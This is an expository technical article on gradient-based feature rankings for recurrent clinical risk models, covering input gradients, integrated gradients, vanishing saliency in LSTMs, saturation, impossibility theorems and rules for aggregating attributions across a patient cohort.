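# Gradient-based feature rankings in recurrent clinical models, and the tests of whether they reflect what the model learned

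## Recurrent networks, input gradients and feature rankings

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary of the earlier steps forward. In medicine, researchers train RNNs on electronic health records to estimate a patient's risk of an event such as death in hospital or sudden deterioration. The output is a single number with no explanation. One common way to explain it is to compute the input gradient, which measures how much the output would change for a slight change in each entry in the record, and then rank the clinical features by the result. Studies present these rankings for single patients and for whole cohorts.

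A gradient-based feature ranking can look medically sensible and still have little to do with what the network learned. Input gradients are one of several attribution methods, which score each input for its part in a prediction. Some of these methods produce much the same output when the network's weights are random or when it was trained on shuffled labels. To judge whether rankings from recurrent clinical models have the same fault, we need to know how the models and the scores work.

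### From a patient record to a risk score

Hospital data arrive at irregular intervals. A nurse may chart heart rate every hour while the laboratory reports creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, once a day. Recurrent models usually need the record on a regular grid of T time steps by N features. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, built a version that several later teams reused. They took the first 48 hours of 21,139 intensive care stays from the public MIMIC-III database and divided each into 48 hourly steps. About 13% of the stays ended in death in hospital. For each variable, they kept the last measurement in a step. If there was none, they carried the previous value forward, or used a preset "normal" value if there was no previous one. A 0/1 flag for each variable, called the mask, marks whether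 the value was measured in that step. With the masks and a separate column for each level of the categorical variables, 17 variables became 76 inputs per step.

An invented fragment of such a grid looks like this:

| Hour | Heart rate | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Creatinine mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 1.0 (preset normal value) | 0 |
| 2 | 93 | 1.8 (measured) | 1 |
| 3 | 97 | 1.8 (carried forward) | 0 |
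| 4 | 104 | 1.8 (carried forward) | 0 |

Here one blood test fills three cells, so a method that scores cells will give it three separate scores, although nobody could change the reading for hour 3 without also changing the one for hour 4. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, filled gaps backwards as well as forwards, so a cell in their grid can hold the result of a test from a later hour. A high score for "creatinine at hour 3" is therefore weaker evidence about hour 3 than it seems.

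The network works through the grid row by row. At step *t* it combines the current row $x_t$ with the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, a list of numbers left over from the previous step, to produce a new hidden state. In the simplest design,

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b).$$

Training sets the weights *W*, *U* and *b*, which are the same at every step. After the last step, a final layer computes a score $s = v^\top h_T + c$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability.

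Simple recurrent networks have trouble retaining information over many steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second running record, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates that control it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) \\
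h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new information is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state. With the forget gate near 1 and the input gate near 0, a cell can hold a value almost unchanged for many hours. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly, with two gates and no separate cell state.

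Harutyunyan and colleagues found that LSTMs beat linear models on all four of their prediction tasks, though for mortality only three of the six LSTM variants did so by a statistically significant margin.

### Recurrent models beside transformers

*Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* (Hama, Alsaleh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 studies that predicted patient outcomes from sequences of diagnosis codes. Of these, 47 used recurrent networks and 22 used transformers, which relate all entries of a sequence to one another directly instead of passing a state along. The review's search ended in May 2023, and the balance has since shifted toward transformers, which include the largest new models of health records. For example, the Comet models in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) have up to a billion parameters and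 a training set drawn from 115 billion medical events.

Transformers and recurrent networks often differ little in accuracy on the hourly grid. Chen and colleagues compared a transformer with an LSTM by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. For intensive care mortality, the transformer reached 0.806 and the LSTM 0.794, but the LSTM did better on a second measure that gives more weight to the rare deaths (0.291 against 0.264). The transformer led more clearly on 30-day readmission, 0.666 to 0.616. A plain tree-based model that used counts of events beat both on mortality (0.830), which suggests that the format of the data mattered more than the choice of network. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) found that a transformer simulated sepsis patients most accurately, but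 used a two-layer GRU because it was simpler and good enough.

Recurrent networks are also still used in patient care. VC-MAES, a warning system at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea, gives ward patients a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of a major adverse event in the next six hours. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* describes its routine use there, and *Preserving Informative Presence* describes its architecture as a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the hourly data both forward and backward in time. New recurrent designs still appear, such as *TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (2026). In other recent work, such as *LLM4EHR* (2026), the LSTM and a GRU variant are baselines for a new transformer.

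Gradient methods also work on non-recurrent models. Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality*, applied one to a transformer for heart failure patients and averaged the results over the cohort to rank risk factors. However, these methods are poorly suited to some of the newest systems. The model in *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs* (2026) simulates 20 possible futures for a patient, and the risk score is the fraction that end in death. That fraction has no useful gradient with respect to the record, so an analyst would have to take the gradient of some other quantity.

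### Gradients and two ways of extending them

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009; journal version 2010), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed explaining a classifier's decision by the gradient of the predicted probability at the case in question. The sign of each entry gives the direction in which the probability moves when that feature increases slightly, and the absolute value gives the amount. The researchers wanted an explanation for each case because a global one can hide what happens locally. In their iris example, *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *Iris versicolor*, and *Iris virginica* has larger ones, so petal size pushes the prediction in opposite directions for different flowers, and an average over all of them could cancel out.

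Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to deep image classifiers. They reasoned that the size of a weight in a linear model shows the importance of its pixel. Near any given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the weights of that function are the gradient. They plotted the gradient's absolute value for every pixel and called the result a saliency map.

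For a patient record, write *F* for the model's output and $x_{t,i}$ for feature *i* at step *t*. The input gradient is

$$g_{t,i} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,i}}.$$

The saliency map then has the same shape as the record, which for one patient in the benchmark above is 48 × 76, or 3,648 values. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them. The pass runs from the last hour to the first and multiplies by another factor at each step, so the product often shrinks towards zero for early hours (vanishing saliency). Ranking the features also requires a rule for combining each feature's values across hours, and a ranking for a cohort requires a rule for combining patients.

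*F* can be the score *s* or the probability *p*. Since $\partial p/\partial x = p(1-p)\,\partial s/\partial x$, using *p* instead of *s* multiplies all of a patient's gradients by the same factor, *p*(1 − *p*), and does not change the ranking of that patient's features. It does change how much the patient contributes to an average across patients, because the factor is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%.

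A feature can have a large effect on a model's output and still have a gradient near zero, because the gradient measures only the slope at the current input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 only because of *x*. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) notes that gated networks such as LSTMs and GRUs are prone to this problem because their sigmoid and tanh functions are almost flat at very high or very low inputs, even when those inputs are significant. The gradient for lactate may therefore be tiny in a patient whose lactate is so extreme that the predicted risk has levelled off.

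Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the input value, $x_{t,i}\, g_{t,i}$. Shrikumar and colleagues describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. For heart rate in raw units, this means comparing the patient with one whose heart has stopped. After standardisation, which subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, zero is the average value, and the product estimates the effect of the feature's difference from its average. It still relies on the slope at one point, so it also fails on the flat function above.

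Integrated gradients (IG), the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces that slope with an average. It needs a baseline *x*′, a reference input that stands for absent information. With a single index *i* for all cells of the grid,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the patient's values. For the flat function with a baseline of 0 and *x* = 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the input differs from the baseline by 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the full change in output.

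That agreement is general. By the chain rule, the sum over *i* of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which *F* changes along the path, so integrating it gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

The attributions sum to the output minus the baseline output, a property called completeness. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and completeness can be used to check the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM-based translation system because the network was so nonlinear.

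Completeness fixes only the total of the 3,648 attributions, so many ways of dividing that total satisfy it. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), IG assigns the whole change in output to *x*₁, while the Shapley–Shubik method from economics assigns half to each variable. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced IG, acknowledges that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

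The user must also choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. Clinical data have no obvious equivalent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists all zeros, the population mean and samples from the training data among the common options. When values are standardised, the first two are the same and represent a patient whose readings are all average. If the masks are also zero, the baseline represents a patient with no recorded measurements. The path from that baseline to a real record then includes mask values such as 0.5, which did not occur in training.

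### Units and baselines can reverse a ranking

Suppose a model computes

risk = 0.5 × creatinine (mg/dL) + 0.03 × heart rate,

where "risk" is a score that may exceed 1. The gradients are simply the coefficients, 0.5 and 0.03, and creatinine comes first by a wide margin. But 0.5 is the effect of one milligram per decilitre, a large change for a kidney, and 0.03 is the effect of one heartbeat per minute. If the standard deviations are 1 and 20, the gradients per standard deviation are 0.5 and 0.6, and heart rate comes first. The model is the same in both cases.

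Laboratories in many countries report creatinine in micromoles per litre (1 mg/dL is 88.4 µmol/L). Rewriting the formula in that unit reduces the creatinine coefficient to 0.0057, so heart rate ranks first even without standardisation. The table adds the other two methods for a patient with a creatinine of 2 mg/dL and a heart rate of 90, in a population with average values of 1 mg/dL and 85.

| Method | Creatinine | Heart rate | First place |
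|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, creatinine in mg/dL | 0.5 | 0.03 | Creatinine |
| Gradient, creatinine in µmol/L | 0.0057 | 0.03 | Heart rate |
| Gradient, standardised inputs | 0.5 | 0.6 | Heart rate |
| Gradient times input, original units | 1.0 | 2.7 | Heart rate |
| IG, average patient as baseline | 0.5 | 0.15 | Creatinine |

The last row does not change with the units, provided that the baseline is converted along with the input. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this property among the method's axioms as affine scale invariance. IG does depend on the choice of baseline. With a baseline of zeros in the original units, it would give 1.0 and 2.7, as gradient times input does.

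Standardising removes the arbitrary unit but makes the ranking depend on how much each variable varies in the training cohort. In a hospital where heart rate had a standard deviation of 15, its standardised gradient would be 0.45 and creatinine would rank first again. Harutyunyan and colleagues computed their standard deviations after filling in missing values. A rarely measured test then has many identical "normal" entries, which artificially reduce its standard deviation and therefore its standardised gradient. Masks are also hard to rank against other inputs, because a one-unit change in a mask is the full change from "not measured" to "measured", and no common scale makes that comparable with one standard deviation of heart rate.

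### Three questions about one list

Even with the units settled, readers can take a ranking to show which inputs would change the model's output, which predict the outcome in the data, or which cause the outcome in patients. Gradients directly measure only the first, the model's sensitivity to its inputs.

The answers can differ in ordinary cases. Creatinine and urea both rise when kidneys fail, so a network may rely on creatinine alone. Urea then has a gradient near zero, even though it is still a good predictor of death. Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect shock, so the presence of a result can predict death even though the test doesn't cause it. Doctors also give the sickest patients drugs that raise blood pressure, so a model may associate these drugs with high risk even when stopping them would be fatal.

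Sarpong and Commey count the confusion of attribution with causal effect as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. The language used to describe interpretability can add to this confusion. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, quote a view that a more interpretable system makes it easier to identify cause and effect between its inputs and outputs. This is true of the software, since editing the creatinine value changes the score, but it implies nothing about how kidney function affects the patient. It is a smaller step to infer that a feature predicts the outcome because the model is sensitive to it, but that inference also needs evidence. Rao and colleagues reported cancers and liver failure as underappreciated risk factors in heart failure because their transformer gave weight to them. The attributions alone would not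 establish this, but the model's accuracy lends it some support, since the model put 84.5% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order of survival, against 72.8% for an adapted standard score.

A feature ranking may also be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. By this argument, a clinician who approves of a ranking with creatinine at the top has compared it only with medical knowledge, not with the network's reasoning.

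Better decisions by users also don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works. A faithful ranking can also look wrong to users, which may matter more in a hospital. If a network has learned a quirk of local record-keeping, a ranking that reflects it will look wrong to a doctor, and a plausible ranking will hide the fault.

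Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation loses information by simplifying the model, so it will always disagree with the model on some input. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular kind of model and task, and in which regions of the input space.

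## What theory says about gradients in recurrent networks

Input gradients can misrepresent how a model uses a patient's record, for purely mathematical reasons. Gradients for early hours usually shrink as they pass back through the network. Even in the last hour, a gradient can differ greatly from the effect of a realistic change in a blood test or diagnosis code on the model's output.

### The chain rule through time

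In the simple recurrent network, a small change in the input at step *t* alters $h_t$, which alters $h_{t+1}$, and so on until $h_T$ alters the score $s = v^\top h_T + c$. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along the way:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t} = v^\top \left(\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

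Training uses backpropagation through time to find gradients with respect to the weights. For attribution, the analyst keeps the weights fixed and continues the calculation to the inputs.

Each factor in the brackets equals $D_k U$, where *U* holds the recurrent weights and $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix of tanh slopes, $1-h_k^2$, each at most 1. For the first of 48 hourly steps, the product contains 47 copies of *U* and 47 slope matrices. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through a case in which *U* at least halves the length of any vector. The gradient then shrinks at least as fast as $0.5^{T-1}$, which over 48 hours is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the weights are large, the product can grow uncontrollably instead.

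### Forget gates and the first hour

The LSTM's cell state gives information a second route through time. With the gates and the new content held fixed, the derivative of $c_t$ with respect to $c_{t-1}$ is simply $f_t$. No weight matrix or tanh slope comes between one cell state and the next. Livi (2025), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, starts from the exact derivatives of the hidden and cell states together. For a signal that stays in one cell until the last step, he obtains

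$$\left.\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t}\right|_{\text{cell path}} = o_T\,(1-\tanh^2 c_T)\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k .$$

The factor in front of the product is the same for every hour, so only the forget gates determine the decay. There are 47 forget gates between the first hour and the last. The table shows an earlier hour's weight as a fraction of the last hour's, assuming that the gate is constant and that an input has the same immediate effect on the cell at every hour.

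| Forget gate | Hour 24 | Hour 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 0.95 | 29% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 79% | 62% |

The same formula holds for a GRU with $1-z_t$ in place of $f_t$, where the gate $z_t$ sets how much of the hidden state the network overwrites.

A real LSTM has many cells with different gates, and the average gate predicts the decay poorly. Suppose two cells contribute equally to the score and have gates of 0.9 and 0.99. The first hour then keeps 32% of the last hour's weight, compared with 7% if both gates were at their average of 0.945. The cells with the longest memory dominate at long distances. Livi, who studied gradients during training, also found that a mixture of timescales slows the decay. In some of his trained networks, the decay followed a power law instead of an exponential.

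Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, had reached the forget gate by a rougher route. They treated the hidden state as the network's only memory, dropped every term that contains a recurrent weight matrix, and arrived at

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_t)\odot f_t .$$

Multiplied over many steps, this approximation includes the factor $o_t(1-\tanh^2 c_t)$ at every step, while the cell path contains it only once. With a forget gate of 0.99, an output gate of 0.9 and a cell state of 0.2, the approximation gives the first hour 0.07% of the last hour's weight, while the cell path gives it 62%. The error occurs in the step back from $h_{t-1}$ to $c_{t-1}$, where the approximation omits a division by the previous step's factor, $o_{t-1}(1-\tanh^2 c_{t-1})$. With that division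 included, the intermediate factors cancel and Livi's product remains. Ismail and colleagues were right that the forget gate matters, and the saliency of their LSTMs did concentrate in late steps in tests with planted signals, but their formula exaggerates the decay.

They justified dropping the weight terms on the grounds that these vanish if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is below 1. Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *h-detach*, examined the case of large weights. The routes through the hidden state multiply more weights together with each step, so large weights can make these routes outweigh the cell path. The team randomly blocked the hidden-state routes during training. On a task that required copying symbols after a delay of 300 steps, ordinary LSTMs reached about 82% accuracy at best, and those with blocking reached about 100%. This suggests that the cell path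 carries the long-range information. Input gradients pass through the same state-to-state derivatives, so an early hour may have a large gradient in a network with large recurrent weights. Whether saliency vanishes therefore depends on the trained network, and an analyst can check by plotting the average size of the gradient at each hour.

The size of an early hour's gradient also depends on which hidden states the score uses. If the output layer averages the hidden states of all 48 hours, the first hour has a direct route to the score through $h_1$. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) argues similarly, for a related family of models, that an early input has little influence on any one distant output but influences many outputs, so its total influence can be substantial. In a bidirectional LSTM, the backward half ends at hour 1. If the score combines that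 final backward state with the forward state at hour 48, gradients tend to be smallest in the middle of the record. If the score uses both states at hour 48, the backward half has processed only that hour and contributes nothing to the gradients for earlier hours.

Risk factors change during a hospital stay, so a ranking dominated by the last few hours would favour the factors that matter late. *Relaxed Parameter Sharing* (Oh, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that networks whose weights could vary over time beat standard LSTMs at predicting respiratory failure, shock and death from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The researchers took this as evidence that risk factors change over time.

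### Decay in state-space models

Recent theory has concentrated on state-space models such as Mamba, which are also recurrent but update their state without a tanh:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

The entries of $A_t$ act as forget gates. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that if $A_t$ is diagonal with entries between 0 and 1, the gradient of an output with respect to an earlier input decays at least exponentially with distance, at a rate set by the largest entry. When they measured gradients in Mamba language models, they found the predicted straight line on a logarithmic scale before and throughout training, so the decay is not only a result of what the models learned from text.

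One of their experiments also helps show whether small early gradients accurately reflect how little a model uses early inputs. They fed images to several networks as sequences of 1,024 pixels and added noise to either the first or the last 32 pixels. Mamba's accuracy fell from 67.4% without noise to 65.8% with noise at the start and 12.6% with noise at the end. A transformer lost more accuracy from noise at the start. Mamba's small early gradients therefore correctly reflected its limited use of early inputs. The same may be true of a clinical LSTM, in which case the ranking is faithful and the model makes little use of data from the first day.

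Exponential decay results from the network's design, and a different design can avoid it. Wang and colleagues fixed one channel of $A_t$ at 1 so that its contents do not decay. *Sessa* (2026) feeds a weighted combination of all earlier outputs back into each step, which makes the decay polynomial.

Gates cause a separate problem for gradient times input. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) showed that when two quantities that both depend on the input are multiplied, the method counts their product twice. For example, if the quantities are 2*x* and 3*x*, the output is 6*x*². At *x* = 1 the output is 6, but gradient times input is 12. IG gives the correct total of 6. In the paper's tests on Mamba, the attributions summed to values far from the output. Gradient times input can make a similar error in an LSTM, which multiplies its input gate by new content that depends on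 the same input, but a sigmoid gate is not linear, so the total need not be exactly double. *MambaLIFT* (2026) produces attributions with the correct total for an image model, and separates the part that travels through the recurrent state from the part due to input-dependent parameters.

### The local derivative of a hidden state

The last factor in the chain rule, $\partial h_t/\partial x_t$, measures how the input at step *t* changes the hidden state at the same step. It is easy to mistake for the input gradient, but it leaves out the later steps and the output layer, so it doesn't measure the input's effect on the predicted risk. A study of bladder cancer patients nevertheless ranked features by this local derivative.

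The two can disagree even at the last step. For example, a network might have two hidden units, both near zero, where the tanh slope is about 1. Feature A enters the first unit with weight 0.2, and feature B enters the second with weight 2. The output layer multiplies the first unit by 3 and the second by −0.1.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Local derivative (hidden state) | 0.2 | 2 |
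| Full gradient (score) | 0.6 | −0.2 |

B is ten times as important as A by the local derivative, but a third as important by the full gradient, under which B lowers the risk.

The gap can be wider at early steps. A network may discard everything before hour 24 and still have large local derivatives in those hours, because its hidden state responds to each input before discarding it. A saliency map made of local derivatives would not show the vanishing gradient, so those hours would appear to affect the score when they don't. The local derivative also gives one number per hidden unit for each feature. The analyst has to combine these with a sum or a norm, which gives hidden units that have no effect on the score the same weight as those that do.

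### Saturation hides decisive features

Consider a score that depends on lactate *L* (in mmol/L) and heart rate *R*:

$$s = -3 + 5\,\sigma\big(3(L-4)\big) + 0.01\,(R-85).$$

The sigmoid acts as a switch that turns on at a lactate of about 4. For a patient with a heart rate of 85, raising lactate from 1 to 8 increases the predicted risk from 5% to 88%. But at *L* = 8 the switch is fully on, and the slope with respect to lactate is only 0.00009. With standard deviations of 2 for lactate and 20 for heart rate, the standardised gradients are about 0.0002 and 0.2. Heart rate therefore ranks first, with a gradient about 1,000 times larger, although lactate is the reason for the high score.

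Gradient times input fails here too. Sarpong and Commey describe it as integrated gradients (IG) with a baseline of zero and a single step, so it never samples the steep part of the curve. Full IG, with a baseline lactate of *L* = 1 and heart rate of *R* = 85, attributes 5.0 to lactate and 0 to heart rate. This is why *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025) classes plain gradients as measures of output sensitivity rather than attributions in the classical sense.

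Saturation also makes a small gradient at an early hour harder to interpret. An LSTM could detect a very high lactate at hour 2 through a saturated unit and hold the result until hour 48 in a cell with a forget gate of 1. The gradient for lactate at hour 2 would be close to zero even though the network had fully retained the event. A plot of gradient size by hour can't distinguish this network from one that has lost the information, but replacing the high lactate with a normal value and running the model again can.

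*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that no attribution method can satisfy two natural demands together. The first is that a feature should score zero if the output does not respond to it near the patient's values. The second is completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the difference between the patient's output and a baseline output. If the output is flat around the patient but differs from the baseline output, the first demand makes every score zero, so the scores can't sum to that difference. The paper also shows that completeness requires a baseline. If a model outputs the same risk for everyone, each feature should score zero, and zeros can't sum to that risk. A chart that divides a patient's whole 30% risk among features, with no reference patient, therefore has no consistent meaning.

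### Codes, filled-in values and masks

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, and many clinical inputs can't change by a tiny amount. A diabetes code *d* is 0 or 1. Suppose two otherwise identical networks add 2*d* and 2*d*³ to the score. They give every patient the same score, because the expressions agree at 0 and 1. But their gradients with respect to *d* are 2 and 6 for a patient with diabetes, and 2 and 0 for a patient without it. The useful quantity is the difference between the scores with and without the code, which is 2 in both networks and takes two runs of the model to compute.

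*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows this more generally. Two of its test models agree on every input that occurs in the data, and neither needs a certain variable for those inputs. Plain gradients, IG, a temporal version of IG and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) all gave that variable a nonzero score in one of the two models. A hospital has little interest in how a model behaves on impossible records, even if the scores describe that behaviour correctly. IG is right about the diabetes code if that is the only input, because completeness requires a score of 2. With several interacting codes, IG's path passes through patients who have half of each diagnosis, and how it divides the score among the codes depends on the model's behaviour for those patients.

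Plain gradients also give scores to codes that the patient does not have. Gradient times input gives each of these codes a score of zero, even when not having the diagnosis lowers the risk.

When a test result is carried forward to fill later hours, its effect on the score is the sum of the gradients at every hour it fills. If a creatinine result fills hours 2 to 4 and the gradients there are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 per mg/dL, a small change in the result would change the score at a rate of 0.15 per mg/dL. A ranking that used only the largest gradient would understate this by almost half. Carrying results forward also makes vanishing saliency affect old tests less than old events. With a forget gate of 0.9, a test from hour 2 carried forward to hour 48 has 47 copies, whose combined weight is 9.9 times that of the last hour alone. A diagnosis code recorded only in hour 2 has a single copy, with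 0.8% of the last hour's weight. The network can therefore use old test results much more easily than old events, and a ranking will tend to favour the tests.

When a measurement is missing and the grid holds a preset normal value, the gradient measures the effect of changing a constant that is the same for all such patients. The gradient for a mask has a related flaw. It is computed with the creatinine value fixed, but without the test that value would have been different too. To measure the effect of the test, an analyst would have to delete its result, fill the gap by the usual rule and run the model again.

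### The impossibility theorems

IG avoids the saturation problem by comparing the patient with a baseline, but the comparison creates another problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that any method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves near a given input. Such methods include IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. A method is linear if, when a model's output is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, it gives each feature the score it would get if its term were the whole model.

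Together the two properties leave no freedom in an additive model. If creatinine contributes a term *g*, its attribution must be *g* at the patient's value minus *g* at the baseline. The shape of *g* in between, and on either side of the patient's value, has no effect. Take a baseline of 1 mg/dL, a patient at 2, and two possible models:

| Creatinine | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
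| Contribution in model A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Contribution in model B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

IG and SHAP both give creatinine an attribution of +0.5 in models A and B. But a slightly higher creatinine would raise the patient's predicted risk in model A and lower it in model B. Any rule that infers this direction from the attribution alone must give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. If the rule answers at random, saying "raises" with probability *q*, it is right about A with probability *q* and about B with probability 1 − *q*. These probabilities sum to 1 for any *q*, as they do for a coin flip.

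The theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), the preprint of the same work, applies when the inputs are continuous and the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that bend like model B. Neural networks easily meet the second condition. The theorem shows that attributions can fail this badly for some model in the class, but not how often trained clinical networks resemble model B. U-shaped risks are common in medicine, though. For example, both low and high potassium are dangerous.

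The theorem does not apply in several cases. In a linear model, the attribution is the coefficient times the difference from the baseline, so its sign shows the direction of the effect. The plain gradient is not complete, and it gives the right direction for small enough changes, though these may be far smaller than any change a doctor would care about. Binary inputs do not meet the continuity condition. If an additive model includes a diabetes code and the baseline is 0, the attribution equals the effect of removing the code. Some newer methods are neither complete nor linear, such as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), whose scores only rank a language model's components against one another. A method the theorem does not cover can still be inaccurate. Bilodeau and colleagues favour deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. To learn what happens as creatinine rises,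 one can enter 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 and compare the model's scores, which immediately distinguishes model A from model B.

Later papers sometimes misstate this result. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but IG has both. The paper's own theorem is about retraining. When two features are strongly correlated, as creatinine and urea are, equally accurate models can rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one training run to the next, and the only stable alternative is to rank the two features as tied. The team checked the proof in the proof language Lean. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability. A reversal after retraining therefore doesn't prove that either ranking was unfaithful to its own model, but it does mean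 that one model's ranking can't establish which of two correlated lab tests matters more.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that feature-by-feature attribution fails on even very simple functions when they contain a single group of correlated features, and that scoring whole groups avoids the problem. In a patient record, the hourly values filled in from one creatinine result are an obvious group.

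## From one patient's gradients to a ranking for a whole cohort

A cohort ranking condenses thousands of patients' saliency maps into one ordered list of features. To produce it, researchers must decide how to combine gradients across hours and patients, and when to discard their signs. These decisions can change which feature ranks first even when the model and its gradients stay the same.

### Five rules

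Let $a^{(j)}_{t,i}$ be the attribution of feature *i* at hour *t* for patient *j*, in a cohort of *J* patients with *T* hours each. It may be a plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients (IG). The mean absolute attribution is

$$M_i = \frac{1}{JT}\sum_{j}\sum_{t}\big|a^{(j)}_{t,i}\big| .$$

With plain gradients, this is the mean absolute gradient, the model's average sensitivity to one cell of the grid in either direction. The signed mean keeps the plus and minus signs:

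$$S_i = \frac{1}{JT}\sum_{j}\sum_{t}a^{(j)}_{t,i} .$$

Researchers who use it usually order the features by $|S_i|$. A compromise is to add up each patient's hours with their signs, take the absolute value of that sum, and then average over patients:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\Big|\sum_{t}a^{(j)}_{t,i}\Big| .$$

The other two rules start from a single score $m^{(j)}_i$ for each patient and feature, such as the patient's own mean absolute gradient. The median rule ranks features by the middle value of $m^{(j)}_i$ across patients. The top-*k* count is the number of patients for whom the feature is among the *k* highest:

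$$C^{(k)}_i = \#\big\{\,j : m^{(j)}_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest of } m^{(j)}_1,\dots,m^{(j)}_N\big\} .$$

The first three rules are related. Adding numbers with mixed signs can only reduce the total, so

$$T\,|S_i| \;\le\; R_i \;\le\; T\,M_i .$$

A wide gap between $R_i$ and $TM_i$ means that a feature's effects cancel between hours within the same patient, while a wide gap between $T|S_i|$ and $R_i$ means that they cancel between patients. All three quantities come from the same saliency maps, so a study could report them together with almost no extra computation.

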